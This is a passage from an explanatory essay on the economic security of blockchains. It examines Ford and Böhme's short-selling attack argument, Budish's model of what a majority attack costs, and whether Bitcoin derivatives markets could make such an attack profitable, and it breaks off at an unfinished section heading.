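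Ford and Böhme have a recipe too. Their attacker bets on the consequences of whatever S's designer assumes participants won't do, and then does it. If the designer repairs S but relies on a new assumption, the recipe produces a new attacker. The similarity to Gödel's proof is limited, though. Gödel's statement follows from the axioms by logic alone, while P's profit depends on facts about the world, including the cost of the attack, the fall in the price, the size of the market and whether anybody will take the other side of the bet.

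The designer counts only payoffs inside S, but P counts all of them, like the miner with the short position in the earlier example. A rational person can therefore, without contradiction, break a system that is secure against rational people. So the argument defeats only the assumption that people maximise their payoff inside S. They may still maximise their total payoff, but the designer can't conclude anything about security from that without knowing what they can gain outside S. *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails* (Leshno, Pass and Shi, 2024) defines a protocol's economic security by what an attack costs and leaves out what it earns, partly because bets that the attacker has made elsewhere aren't observable within a model of the protocol.

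### When the bet pays

Ford and Böhme don't say how large P's short position must be, but the condition is easy to derive. Let N be the size of the position in dollars, p the probability that the attack succeeds, and d the fraction by which a successful attack lowers the price. Let C be the cost of the attack, minus anything P earns inside S while carrying it out. If the attack succeeds, the position gains dN. If it fails and the price stays where it was, the position gains nothing. P therefore expects to make a profit when

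p × d × N > C.

Suppose the attack costs $8 million, has a 50% chance of success, and would lower the price by 30%. Each dollar of the short position then earns 15 cents on average, so P needs a position of more than $8 million/0.15, or about $53 million.

This ignores the fee that the lender of the coins charges in practice. If the fee is f for each dollar of the position, the condition becomes N(pd − f) > C. A fee of 5 cents raises the required position from $53 million to $80 million, and with a fee of 15 cents or more no position is large enough. If P builds the position slowly to keep it secret, P pays fees for longer.

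P may also own some of S's coins, and under proof of stake P probably has to. *Security Analysis of Blockchain-based Cryptocurrency*, a 2025 survey, considers an attacker who owns A coins and has borrowed and sold B more. If the value of a coin falls from i to l, the attacker gains (i − l)(B − A). The first A coins of the short position only offset the loss on the attacker's own coins. In the illustration, if P also has to hold $20 million of coins during the attack, the required short position rises from $53 million to $73 million.

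Defenders of blockchains sometimes rely on a fall in the price as well. Nakamoto argued that an attacker would destroy the value of their own wealth, which assumes that d is large. But a large d also makes a short position more profitable. If d is close to zero, P's bet earns nothing, but an attacker who owns coins also loses little from a double spend. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, say there is only weak evidence that double spends crash the price.

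The cost C is also disputed. *Targeted Nakamoto* (2024) considers an attacker who bets through a forward sale, an agreement to deliver bitcoins on a later date at a price fixed now. The attacker can make this bet regardless of how much hash power the honest miners have, but the more they have, the more the attacker needs to overtake them. The attack is therefore less profitable on a blockchain with more honest mining. But Gans and Halaburda (2023), in *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*, find that C can be negative unless the attacker is a complete outsider to the system. If C is negative, the attack is profitable even without a short position.

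### Whether the premises guarantee an attack

The three premises imply that there is a way to break S and that somebody can afford it, but not that the attack would be profitable. They therefore don't support Ford and Böhme's claim that their argument "effectively guarantees the existence of attacks" on open systems that assume rationality. Suppose S is worth $100 million in total, breaking it costs $30 million, and the market can absorb a short position of only $10 million. An outsider with $100 million meets all the requirements of the argument, but would lose at least $20 million by attacking, even if the coin became worthless. Ford and Böhme point out that the total value of S limits how much P has to spend, but this limit may be far higher than what P can win.

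They expect the bet to become more attractive over time because, as S grows, so do the outside markets for speculating on it. A system that relies on rationality would then be safe only until it becomes a large enough target. In the break-even condition, N rises as S grows, but C normally rises too, because a more valuable coin attracts more miners and makes stake more expensive. The argument doesn't show which will grow faster.

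Ford and Böhme also say that P could create S′ if it didn't already exist. P can launch a blockchain with an exchange on it, but that won't produce traders who want to bet. In *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (2023), Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues, including Ford, criticise the 2019 attack because it requires financial instruments that don't exist or are "not well-established in the cryptocurrency markets". They replace the short position with bribes to the participants, paid out of the proceeds of a double spend.

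The outside system must also keep working while S fails. Zhang and colleagues assume that theirs doesn't rely on rationality. Ford and Böhme's example of S′ is a blockchain like Ethereum, which does rely on incentives, so by their own argument somebody might break S′ before P has collected. This risk does little to protect the users of S, since P needs S′ only until the bet pays out. P could avoid the risk by using a conventional exchange, but the first premise guarantees P's anonymity only in S. The exchange may check its customers' identities and would then know who had a huge short position on the day that S failed.

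A rationality assumption can also fail without any outside bet. *Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) describes an attack in which users announce on a public message board that they will help censor the blockchain and how much power they have. If users know that others are willing to join, joining and stating one's power truthfully is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing their own strategy at any stage of the game. The attack involves no bribes or other outside payments.

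### Who takes the other side of the bet

Ford and Böhme mention another premise but don't number it. P can sell short only if somebody buys, so there must be people who think S is secure and are willing to bet on it. Such people are easy to find as long as most traders haven't heard of the argument or don't believe it. It is less clear what happens once traders accept the argument.

Economists proved in the 1980s that nobody can profit by trading on private information if the market is in an efficient equilibrium, all traders are rational, and everybody knows how the others get their information. Under these conditions, an offer to trade reveals what the trader knows. If a stranger wanted to sell $53 million of a coin short, buyers would become suspicious and lower their price. Real markets don't meet these conditions. People also sell coins because they need cash, want to reduce their risk,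 or disagree about the price, and P can hide orders among theirs.

In a small model, a coin is worth $100 if nobody attacks. An attack costs $8 million and has a 50% chance of lowering the price to $70, so the coin is worth $85 on average once P has decided to attack. If traders think the chance of an attack is a, they will pay 85a + 100(1 − a) = 100 − 15a dollars per coin. P sells short at that price and expects to buy back at $85, for an average gain of 15(1 − a) dollars per coin.

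If traders think an attack is impossible, they pay $100 and P gains $15 per coin. If they are certain an attack is coming, they pay only $85. P then gains nothing from the bet, so it won't spend $8 million on the attack. But then the traders were wrong to expect an attack, and the price should go back up to $100. As long as the market is large enough for an attack to pay at $100, neither belief can last. The model's equilibrium lies between the two, where P's expected gain equals the cost of the attack and P attacks only some of the time.

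| Largest short position P can build | Its value at $100 a coin | Chance of an attack | Price of the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 533,000 coins | $53 million | 0% | $100.00 |
| 1.07 million coins | $107 million | 50% | $92.50 |
| 5.33 million coins | $533 million | 90% | $86.50 |

In this model, traders who price in attacks make them less frequent but don't eliminate them. Even if everybody accepts Ford and Böhme's argument, only P knows whether there will be an attack this month, and that knowledge is still worth money, more so in a larger market. But the model assumes that buyers can't tell P's orders from anyone else's. If they can, they will offer P only $85, and the attack won't be profitable.

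A lower price also makes the currency easier to attack, as Kroll and colleagues noted. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025) treats Bitcoin's price and its security budget, the money that pays miners to protect it, as depending on each other. If the cost of an attack falls in proportion to the coin's price, the chance of an attack in the middle row of the table rises from 50% to 54%.

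### Whether an honest majority escapes the argument

Ford and Böhme advise designers of open systems to secure them against arbitrary Byzantine behaviour. They concede that this seems impossible if every participant may be Byzantine, and that in practice designers must therefore assume some threshold, such as an honest majority of hash power. But an honest majority is also an assumption about behaviour, and Ford and Böhme say their argument covers "any behavioral assumption, including but not limited to a rationality assumption".

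The argument also applies to a protocol that assumes an honest majority, one that withstands anything that participants with less than half of the hash power can do. Suppose P acquires 51%, opens a short position and attacks. The third premise holds because the protocol depended on nobody with that much hash power misbehaving, and the other two hold as before. A designer therefore can't escape the argument just by following Ford and Böhme's advice.

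The designer might reply that the security theorem is still true, because it guarantees security only if a majority is honest, and P has made that condition false. A designer who relies on rationality can give the same reply, because that designer's theorem applies only if participants care about nothing but their payoffs inside the system. Neither theorem establishes whether its condition will be met.

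The protocols differ mainly in how much P has to pay. Suppose each 1% of the voting power in a system costs $1 million. If a protocol withstands any behaviour by participants with less than a third of the voting power, P has to buy about 34%, for $34 million. With the same 50% chance of success and 30% fall in price, P then needs a short position of $227 million. Suppose another protocol fails if participants with 5% of the voting power break the rules, but its designer has shown that they would lose money inside the system by doing so. P can break this protocol for about $5 million and needs a short position of only $33 million. So Ford and Böhme's argument gives designers a good reason to prefer a protocol that tolerates more misbehaviour, whatever the motive. This conclusion is weaker than theirs, because the better protocol only makes the attack more expensive.

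Bitcoin's developers have disagreed about what honesty requires. In October 2022 they were discussing whether miners should replace an unconfirmed payment with a later version that pays a higher fee. Rubin (2022), in *Does Bitcoin require or have an honest majority or a rational one?*, argued that Nakamoto had assumed an honest majority, not a rational one. For Rubin, being honest means following a rule set in advance, whether or not it is profitable. A shopkeeper who promises to hold an item for one customer but sells it to a higher bidder may make more money, but isn't honest. Rubin thought a system might work better if it could rely on most people being law-abiding.

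O'Connor (2022), replying in the same discussion, objected that a designer could then invent any rule and declare the system secure as long as most people follow it. O'Connor's example was a proof-of-stake blockchain whose users must delete their old signing keys, because a group that kept them could later rewrite the record. Nobody can see whether a user has deleted a key, and a user who keeps it has more options than one who doesn't. O'Connor concluded that an honest majority should result from the design's incentives rather than be assumed. *Honesty and Rationality*, an online explainer about proof of work, similarly warns that the term "honest" can mislead, since users don't have to trust that miners are honest people.

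P is a problem on either view. If people follow the rules because of the rewards, as O'Connor wants, a large enough profit elsewhere can outweigh those rewards for newcomers and existing miners. If many miners are honest by character, P can't recruit them, which makes the attack harder, but P can still bring in more hash power than the honest miners have.

A designer also can't solve the problem by finding a protocol with no threshold. Leshno and colleagues cite proofs that no protocol can both keep adding transactions and remain secure against a sufficiently powerful attacker. They designed a variant of Bitcoin that gives up the guarantee of adding transactions, so a powerful attacker can halt it but can't make it accept conflicting records. P could still bet on the halt, since Ford and Böhme count any failure that traders can observe, including a mere loss of service.

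### What incentives can still do

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden divide blockchain security into two questions, and incentives matter mainly for one of them. The first is how large a share of the hash power or stake an attacker can control before the protocol fails. The second is how unlikely it is that someone will gain a larger share and attack.

Computer scientists have answered the first question for many kinds of protocol. A company that runs its own servers can answer the second from how often those servers break down. Budish and colleagues say that for a blockchain, the second question makes no sense without an economic model of what an attack costs, because the danger is a person with a motive rather than a faulty machine.

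Incentives can therefore be useful even if they don't raise the number of Byzantine participants that a protocol can survive. Mining rewards attract honest hash power, which an attacker has to exceed, and slashing puts the attacker's deposit at risk. Both can raise C. If two protocols have the same threshold but one costs ten times as much to attack, P needs a short position ten times as large to profit from breaking it. Ford and Böhme therefore go too far when they call rationality assumptions "redundant and useless for security", although they are right that a loss inside the system doesn't prove that nobody will attack.

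Budish and colleagues leave part of the second question open. They decline to explain why a particular player is honest or Byzantine, although they mention a well-chosen short position as a possible motive. When they measure an attacker's financial loss, they ignore gains from double spends and short positions. Their measure helps estimate C, but not how much P could earn outside.

Leshno and colleagues suggest that a merchant could estimate the cost of an attack and refuse any payment larger than that. Cheating the merchant would then be unprofitable if the attacker's only gain were the stolen payment. But the rule doesn't limit the attacker's profit from a short position, which may be much larger than any payment.

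Once we count gains outside the system, we must also count losses there. Gans and Halaburda conclude that whatever protects a blockchain from majority attacks lies outside its protocol. Leshno and colleagues reach a similar view because Bitcoin and Ethereum have not suffered such attacks, even though attacks are nearly free in their models. They think the main deterrent may be that users would notice an attack and agree to restore the correct record. P would then have paid for an attack that achieved nothing, and the price might recover before P bought back the coins. Ford and Böhme themselves attribute the rarity of attacks on large systems to risk aversion and other costs.

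### Closed systems, identified users and weak rationality

Ford and Böhme accept that their argument doesn't cover every blockchain. In a closed system whose members know one another's identities and have signed contracts, the victims of an attack can sue. If they have a 50% chance of identifying P and recovering $100 million, the expected cost of the attack in the earlier illustration rises from $8 million to $58 million, and the required short position from $53 million to $387 million. Ford and Böhme say that something similar may be true of a national cryptocurrency that is open to all citizens but verifies their identities, because the police can find and jail an attacker. Both kinds of system give up the anonymous entry that Bitcoin was designed to allow.

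Ford and Böhme also consider a way to keep the system open, which they call weak rationality. The designer assumes that people need a reward to join but that most of them behave honestly once they have a stake in the system. Mining rewards then serve to recruit miners, not to keep them honest. This may well describe many small miners, who run the standard software and have never considered an attack. They acknowledge that, for the system's internal security, weak rationality amounts to a strong honesty assumption.

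Weak rationality therefore has the same problem with newcomers as any other honest-majority assumption. It may hold for most people who join, but Bitcoin's security depends on how much hash power is honest, not how many people are. If ten thousand miners came for the rewards and stayed honest, but have only 45% of the hash power between them, they can't stop one newcomer with the other 55% from attacking.

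## What it costs to take over a blockchain

To outpace the honest miners, a newcomer needs more hash power than all of them together. The cost of getting it is the main part of C in the break-even condition for P's bet, and it depends on how much the honest miners spend. Budish modeled this relationship in a 2025 paper in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*. He concluded that if attackers lose only their running costs, a blockchain has to pay its miners enormous sums to be safe. It can pay far less if attackers also lose their equipment, but that usually requires the currency to collapse.

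### How large the block reward must be

The model measures time in blocks, so one unit of time is ten minutes for Bitcoin. It needs six quantities:

- H is the honest miners' total hash power.
- c is the cost of running one unit of hash power for one block-time, including electricity and the cost of financing the equipment.
- B is the reward for a block in dollars, including fees.
- A is the attacker's hash power as a multiple of H. It must be greater than 1.
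- t is the expected length of the attack in block-times.
- G is the attacker's gain if the attack succeeds, inside or outside the system.

Budish starts from the free-entry result of Kroll and colleagues, that miners' total spending equals the reward:

Hc = B.

An attacker runs A times as much hash power for t block-times, which costs AtHc. The blockchain is secure against a profit-seeking attacker if this is more than the gain:

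AtHc > G.

Since Hc equals B, we can replace one with the other and divide by At:

B > G/(At).

The reward for every single block must therefore be large compared with what somebody could gain from one attack.

The cost of an attack depends on At, where A is the attacker's hash power as a multiple of the honest hash power and t is the attack's length in block-times. Budish supposes that the attacker spreads the payments to be reversed over six blocks and that the victims wait six blocks before handing anything over, so the attack takes at least 12 block-times. The attack is cheapest with 59% of the total hash power, or 1.43 times the honest hash power. It then lasts 14 block-times and costs as much as 1.43 × 14 = 20 blocks of honest mining. With 51%, the attacker overtakes the honest chain so slowly that the attack lasts 57 block-times on average and costs 59 blocks. With 67%, the attack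 lasts only 12 block-times, but the attacker runs twice the honest hash power throughout, so it costs 24 blocks.

The reward per block must therefore be at least a twentieth of the possible gain. If an attacker could gain $1 billion, miners must receive $50 million a block. At 144 blocks a day, that is $7.2 billion a day, or $2.6 trillion a year. Protection against a $40 billion attack costs 40 times as much, $105 trillion a year, which is about equal to world GDP in 2023.

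By the same formula, Bitcoin's actual reward of about $250,000 protects it only against attacks that would gain up to $5 million. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) lists several Bitcoin transactions from 2019 that each moved more than $1 billion, although some may have been between wallets with the same owner.

Victims can make an attack more expensive by waiting longer. If the payments and the waiting period together take a week, protection against a $1 billion attack costs $48 billion a year instead of $2.6 trillion. Another reply to Budish is that a blockchain could spread the cost over more transactions. With 2,000 transactions in a block, each must contribute $25,000 towards the $50 million. With a thousand times as many, each must contribute $25. Budish considers this promising but points out that a busier blockchain may also offer attackers more to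 steal. If an attacker can reverse an hour's worth of average payments, and victims wait an hour, the reward has to be 30% of the value of all payments. He puts the equivalent cost in American finance at no more than 0.1%.

The difference comes from economies of scale. The same police force can protect many banks, and the threat of prison deters people without the courts having to try them. Mining protects a blockchain only while it continues, and its cost rises in proportion to the possible gain from an attack. *The Permissionless Catch-22* (2026), a blog post about a hypothetical file-sharing archive, describes a related problem for open networks in general. Making it cheaper to join attracts more defenders but also makes attacks cheaper, and the defenders have to pay indefinitely while the attacker may have to pay only once.

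### When the rewards pay for the attack

The calculation so far includes what the attacker spends on mining but not what the attacker earns from it. If the attacker's branch wins, the attacker keeps the reward for every block in it. In the example, the attacker does 20 blocks' worth of mining at a cost of 20B and finds about 20 blocks, which are worth about 20B. The rewards cover the cost of mining, so whatever the attacker steals is profit.

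Budish proves that the net cost is exactly zero under three conditions. The attacker's mining costs must be no higher than the honest miners', the difficulty of the puzzle must not change before the attack ends, and the price of the coin must not fall. Suppose instead that the attacker pays a fraction k more than honest miners do, and that the price falls by a fraction d. The net cost is then

(1 + k)AtB − (1 − d)AtB = (k + d)AtB.

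With a reward of $250,000, AtB is $5 million. If mining costs the attacker 10% extra and the price falls by 5%, the attack costs a net $750,000, plus any loss on the coins that the attacker recovers. Moroz and colleagues derived a very similar formula from an earlier draft of Budish's paper.

The condition about difficulty is realistic for Bitcoin, because the software adjusts difficulty only about every two weeks and the attack takes less than two and a half hours. The condition about costs is unrealistic for an outsider attacking Bitcoin, who would have to find a huge amount of spare hash power. In February 2020, according to Moroz and colleagues, the rental marketplace NiceHash offered only enough to match 0.5% of Bitcoin's total. For Expanse, a small cryptocurrency, it regularly offered about 70 times the total, so an attacker there might pay little more than the honest miners. The third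 condition is doubtful for any currency whose users care about security, although the price hasn't fallen after every known attack. Budish himself calls the absence of all frictions unrealistic and treats the theorem as a benchmark.

*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) models blockchains in which miners' computers also do work for paying customers, such as running AI models. An attacker could sell this work too, but that doesn't make the attack cheaper in the model. In a competitive equilibrium, once prices adjust, acquiring half of the security still costs half the value of the block reward, before counting any rewards earned during the attack. Security therefore remains tied to the reward.

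### When the attacker loses the equipment

The costs described so far are flow costs, which the attacker pays only while the attack lasts. The attacker may also lose all the capital used in the attack, which is a stock cost.

Nakamoto expected people to mine on ordinary computers, which would still be useful if Bitcoin failed. Since 2013, however, most Bitcoin miners have used specialised chips called ASICs, which are extremely fast at computing Bitcoin's hash function and useless for almost anything else. Budish estimates that Amazon's entire cloud computing business could supply only about 0.05% of Bitcoin's hash power. If an attack made bitcoins worthless, the chips would become worthless too.

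To find out how much an attacker would lose, let K be the price of the equipment for one unit of hash power. Let r be the cost of capital per block-time, which covers both interest and the loss of value as the equipment ages. Financing the equipment then costs the honest miners rHK per block-time. If this is a share m of all their costs, it equals mB, and their equipment is worth

HK = mB/r.

An outsider needs at least this much equipment. Ignoring the much smaller running costs, an attack that makes it worthless is unprofitable if HK > G, or

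B > (r/m)G.

Budish takes m to be 40%. Because the chips age quickly and mining is risky, he sets the cost of capital at 50% a year, or about 0.0008% per ten minutes. With a reward of $250,000, the equipment is worth 0.4 × $250,000/0.000008 = $12.5 billion. As a check, he calculates that matching Bitcoin's hash power in August 2023 would have taken about 2.3 million machines of a current model, costing $11.5 billion at retail prices.

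The reward per block now has to be only 0.002% of the possible gain instead of 5%, which makes security 2,500 times cheaper.

| Possible gain from an attack | Yearly rewards needed if the attacker loses only running costs | Yearly rewards needed if the equipment becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $13 billion | $5 million |
| $1 billion | $2.6 trillion | $1.1 billion |
| $40 billion | $105 trillion | $42 billion |

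Bitcoin pays its miners about $13 billion a year. That is enough to deter a $5 million theft if attackers keep their equipment, and a theft of up to $12.5 billion if they lose it. Budish thinks the prospect of losing their equipment may explain why nobody has yet carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin.

### The choice between expense and collapse

The lower figures hold only if the attacker's equipment loses its value or is taken away. A court could fine or imprison the attacker, but Nakamoto wanted a system that didn't need courts. Under proof of stake, slashing can confiscate the attacker's coins, within limits. Otherwise the loss has to come from a fall in the currency's price.

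A partial fall in the coin's price can be enough to make mining equipment worthless. In Budish's example, $60 of every $100 in mining revenue covers running costs and $40 pays for the equipment. If the price falls permanently by 20%, revenue drops to $80, which leaves $20 for the equipment and halves its value. A permanent fall of 40% leaves nothing for the equipment.

A fall that large would also hurt everybody who owns the currency or mines it honestly. A saboteur, such as a hostile government or a short seller, would want that outcome. Budish notes that all bitcoins together have been worth as much as $1.4 trillion. An outsider willing to lose $12.5 billion of equipment, about 1% of that total, might be able to destroy most of the currency's value.

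If an attack wouldn't hurt the currency's price, attackers' equipment keeps its value, and deterring a $1 billion theft costs trillions of dollars a year. If an attack would destroy the price, about $1 billion a year is enough to deter the same thief, but the currency becomes a target for anyone who would gain from its destruction. In the abstract of his published article, Budish calls this reliance on collapse "hardly reassuring".

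The stock cost gives some protection against saboteurs, who lose their equipment like any other attacker. A saboteur with purely financial motives would have to gain more than $12.5 billion from the collapse. An attack on Bitcoin is therefore much harder than Ford and Böhme's informal argument suggests, but still possible for someone who can place a large enough bet.

### How well specialised hardware protects

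Most early economic models of mining counted only flow costs. In *Why Fixed Costs Matter for Proof-of-Work Based Cryptocurrencies*, Garratt and van Oordt (2020) argued that this made double spending look far too cheap. They asked how many coins a coalition of existing miners with 51% of the hash power would have to double-spend to make a profit, given that the attack would lower the coin's price.

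Their example uses a Bitcoin mining machine that cost $2,100 in April 2020 and used $1,350 of electricity a year. The attack lasts about 100 block-times and lowers bitcoin's price by 30%. If the miners could sell their machines for the full $2,100 afterwards, they would need to double-spend only 146 bitcoins. If the machines had no other use, they would need to double-spend 303,070. That is nearly twice the largest single transaction that Moroz and colleagues found, although attackers could use several transactions. It also equals about 45,000 block rewards. Budish's figure of $12.5 billion is 50,000 block rewards, so the two estimates are close despite different assumptions about interest, electricity and who attacks.

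The protection would also remain after a large cut in mining rewards. If miners earned only transaction fees, at their 2019 level of 0.42 bitcoins a block, the coalition would still need to double-spend 19,084 bitcoins, compared with 9 if the machines kept their full value.

But miners have less to lose from an attack if the coin's price has already fallen for some other reason. Suppose a $2,100 machine uses $1,350 of electricity a year. At a 20% cost of capital, it has to earn another $420, so it brings in $1,770 a year in equilibrium. If the price then falls by 15%, revenue drops to about $1,505. That still covers the electricity, so the owner keeps mining and the network's hash power doesn't change. But the machine now earns only $155 a year after electricity and is worth about $770. Its owner has nearly two thirds less to lose from an attack, even though the blockchain looks as secure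 as before. Garratt and van Oordt therefore suggest that exchanges wait for more blocks after a steep fall in the price.

Their data on real mining fit this account. When Bitcoin's price was rising above its previous peak, hash power rose about 7.5% for every 10% increase in price. Below the peak, hash power changed by less than 1% for every 10% change in price, as we would expect if miners keep running machines they have already paid for.

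Small currencies that use the same hardware as a large one get much less protection. In February 2020, Bitcoin Cash used the same hash function as Bitcoin but had about a twentieth of its hash power. Moroz and colleagues calculated that a single large Bitcoin pool could have switched to Bitcoin Cash with more than three times that currency's entire hash power. If an attack had ruined Bitcoin Cash without affecting Bitcoin's price, the pool's members could have gone back to mining bitcoins with equipment worth as much as before.

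In all these calculations, specialised hardware deters an attack only because the price falls. In Garratt and van Oordt's formula, if the price doesn't fall, the coalition profits from double-spending any amount. Their answer to Budish's flow-cost figures is convincing for an attacker who wants to steal bitcoins, but they don't consider an attacker who gains from the fall in price.

### Attackers who already mine

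P, the newcomer in Ford and Böhme's argument, has to acquire hash power. Existing miners already have it, and Budish thinks an attack by these insiders may be more realistic because mining is concentrated. In his example, insiders with half of Bitcoin's hash power would risk about $6.25 billion of equipment, half as much as an outsider would.

Insiders also face almost no flow cost because they would be paying for electricity anyway. Garratt and van Oordt point out that until the difficulty changes, a coalition can expect to find the same number of blocks during a successful attack as it would by mining honestly. It loses money only if the coin's price falls. Transaction fees can push an insider's net cost slightly below zero, which is the negative C that Gans and Halaburda found.

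In February 2020, the operators of four pools controlled a majority of Bitcoin's hash power. A pool's operator directs its hash power but doesn't necessarily own the machines. If an attack makes the machines worthless, much of the stock cost falls on the pool's members, so it may not deter the operator. Members can protect themselves by leaving if they notice the attack in time. When the pool GHash.io passed 51% of Bitcoin's hash power in 2014, members threatened to leave, and the pool promised never to exceed 40% again.

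An outsider may also start the attack by recruiting insiders. After a thief took $40 million in bitcoins from the exchange Binance in May 2019, its chief executive considered recruiting large pools to rewrite the chain and return the coins, then dropped the idea.

### Victims who fight back

The victim of a double spend can try to reverse it by renting hash power and extending the original branch until it is the longest again. Moroz and colleagues model this contest as a game in which the attacker and victim take turns either paying for another attack, which captures the disputed payment, or giving up. Every attack lowers the currency's price, so the payment is worth less each time. A victim who gives up also loses reputation, but an anonymous attacker doesn't.

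Suppose the payment is worth $10,000 at first and loses $1,000 of value with every attack by either side. Each attack has a net cost of $3,500, and giving up costs the victim $1,500 in reputation. By the attacker's fourth attack, the payment is worth $4,000, so the attacker would gain $500 if the victim gave up. But the victim would fight back, because spending $3,500 to recover a payment now worth $3,000 loses only $500, compared with $1,500 for giving up. The attacker would then stop, because a fifth attack would cost $3,500 to capture $2,000. The fourth attack is therefore a waste of money, and once the attacker sees this, the same reasoning rules out the third, the second and the first.

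Not attacking is a subgame perfect equilibrium in this game. If every attack reduces the payment's value by the same amount, here $1,000, the equilibrium holds whenever the victim's loss of reputation is greater than that amount. The threat can work even if the first attack costs very little compared with the payment. *ADESS* (2023) uses a variant in which both sides decide after each block whether to mine another, and argues that blockchains may be less vulnerable than Budish's analysis implies.

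The result depends on the contest becoming less profitable as it goes on. Moroz and colleagues mention that David Vorick analysed retaliation informally in 2019 without this assumption and concluded that it wouldn't deter attackers. They also acknowledge that an attacker who robs several victims at once may have more at stake than any one victim, and so may be willing to fight for longer.

Budish accepts the game theory but objects that every large user of Bitcoin would have to be ready to mount a majority attack at a moment's notice. Most of them couldn't do this if so little hash power is available to rent. Counterattacks are more practical on small blockchains, where hash power is easier to find. In February 2020, a monitoring system recorded eight attacks on Bitcoin Gold, worth about $120,000 in total, some of which looked like counterattacks. In one case, the two sides made four moves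 in total. The threat of retaliation hadn't prevented the first attack in that exchange, although the attackers may not have expected any retaliation.

Retaliation also does little to deter an attacker who is betting that the coin's price will fall. They don't need to keep the stolen payment, and in the model of Moroz and colleagues, every counterattack lowers the price further.

### Help from users and courts

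Like Leshno and colleagues, many readers of Budish's first draft in 2018 expected users to restore the correct record after an attack. Users could also cancel the attacker's coins and change the hash function so that the attacker's chips no longer worked. Other readers expected the courts to help a bank or exchange recover its money. Budish accepts that either response could make attacks harder, but says both contradict the idea of a system that needs no trusted people or institutions. He asks whether a large bank would want to depend on "the Bitcoin community" to decide if it should get back billions of dollars.

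Changing the hash function would also make the honest miners' chips worthless. Worse, if miners went back to general-purpose computers, the next attacker would have no specialised equipment to lose, and the blockchain's security would again depend on flow costs alone. Budish credits this point to Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, who wrote in 2016 that users can make an attacker's chips useless this way once, but "the second time you no longer have that option".

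## Whether an attacker can profit by betting against the currency

An attacker who bets that a coin's price will fall can profit only if other traders take the other side of a large enough bet and can pay when they lose. In 2013 there was hardly any market for such bets on Bitcoin. Today traders hold tens of billions of dollars in them, but researchers disagree about whether the market is large enough to make an attack profitable. It probably isn't for an outsider who first has to buy the hash power. An existing miner with 30% of the hash power would need a much smaller bet, but its main problem is that everybody could tell who it was.

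### From Goldfinger to Bitcoin derivatives

When Kroll and colleagues described the Goldfinger attack in 2013, they thought nobody could build a short position in Bitcoin large enough to justify the attack. They considered governments the most plausible attackers, since a government might want to shut down illegal trade and wouldn't need to make a profit.

They modelled the attack as a game between Auric, who wants to destroy the currency, and Bond, who represents its users. Bond first sets the mining reward, and honest miners spend that much on mining. Auric can then destroy the currency by spending slightly more. Suppose the currency is worth $100 million to its users. If Auric would gain $60 million from destroying it, a reward of $60 million deters him. If he would gain $150 million, the users won't pay enough to stop him.

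Bond is worse off if he doesn't know Auric's motives. If Auric's gain could be anything from zero to $200 million, with each value equally likely, Bond's best choice is a reward of $50 million, which saves the currency only a quarter of the time. Kroll and colleagues add that Auric may not have to attack, because a credible threat could frighten people into abandoning the currency.

In *Analysis of Hashrate-Based Double Spending*, Rosenfeld (2014) expected a majority attack to end with Bitcoin collapsing or its users moving to a modified protocol. Rosenfeld concluded that such an attacker probably wouldn't be after bitcoins, and might instead want to protect the existing financial system or profit from a short position.

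The financial instruments needed for Ford and Böhme's attack are now well established for Bitcoin, although Zhang and colleagues objected in 2023 that they weren't. Traders can bet on a fall with futures, whose value follows the price of bitcoin, or with put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price. The usual measure of such a market is open interest, the value of all outstanding contracts. Options on BlackRock's Bitcoin fund began trading in November 2024 and had an open interest of $1.5 billion within a day. By 9 October 2025, it had reached $53.3 billion, according to Kaiko's *Measuring Risk in Crypto Options*.

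### The case that an attack would pay

In 2024, Soroush Farokhnia and Amir Kafshdar Goharshady argued in *Options and Futures Imperil Bitcoin's Security* that an attacker could already profit. They estimated that the hardware for a majority of Bitcoin's hash power would cost roughly $6.77 billion, but argued that a patient attacker could spend much less. According to *Bitcoin Security* (2026), a blog post about their paper, an attacker with 30% of the hash power has more than a 95% chance of reversing six blocks within 34 days, for about $2.9 billion. Many merchants and exchanges treat a payment as final after six blocks, so Farokhnia and Goharshady expect such a reversal to damage trust in Bitcoin and crash its price.

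The lower cost can be calculated from the higher one. To control 30% of the total hash power, an outsider has to add 43% (30/70) of the existing hash power, and 43% of $6.77 billion is $2.9 billion.

Rosenfeld calculates that an attacker with 30% of the hash power has a 15.6% chance of replacing six blocks in a single attempt. Making 18 independent attempts raises the chance of at least one success to 95%. If the attacker abandons each attempt after finding 20 blocks, which takes an outsider of this size about eight hours, 18 attempts take about six days. The estimate of 34 days is therefore conservative.

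Farokhnia and Goharshady count only the price of the hardware, not electricity, and they don't analyse how the market would react to somebody building such a large bet. They think this hardly matters, because the yearly trading volume in Bitcoin derivatives is more than a thousand times the cost of the attack. But trading volume counts a contract every time it changes hands. Rosenthal (2025), in *Sabotaging Bitcoin*, reports that traders exchanged $1.7 trillion of Bitcoin futures on unregulated exchanges in a single month, when outstanding contracts totalled tens of billions.

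An attacker has to hold a position until the price falls, so the position's size should be compared with open interest, which Farokhnia and Goharshady put at a little over $20 billion for options. If the attack lowered the price by 20%, an attacker who had spent $6.77 billion on hardware would need a short position of $34 billion to recover that money, which is more than all the options then outstanding.

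Campbell Harvey of Duke University estimated in 2025 that taking over Bitcoin for a week would cost about $6 billion. That looks low for an outsider buying new machines. Rosenthal puts the price of machines at $14.11 per terahash per second (TH/s), which is a trillion guesses a second, and the whole network at about 1.12 billion TH/s. Matching the network would cost $15.8 billion, so $6 billion would buy only 38% of the machines needed. Such estimates also leave out how long the attacker would wait for the machines and whether anybody would take the bet.

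Another of Harvey's estimates suggests the bet would be harder to profit from. Morningstar's *Gold vs. Bitcoin* (2025) quotes him as writing that a sale of 100,000 bitcoins, worth $11.8 billion, could cut the price by 25%. If building a short position has a similar effect, the attacker pushes the price down before the attack begins. Suppose the price falls from $100,000 to $90,000 while the attacker is selling, then to $80,000 after the attack. The attacker sold at an average of about $95,000 and gains $15,000 per coin instead of $20,000.

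### What an outsider would have to buy

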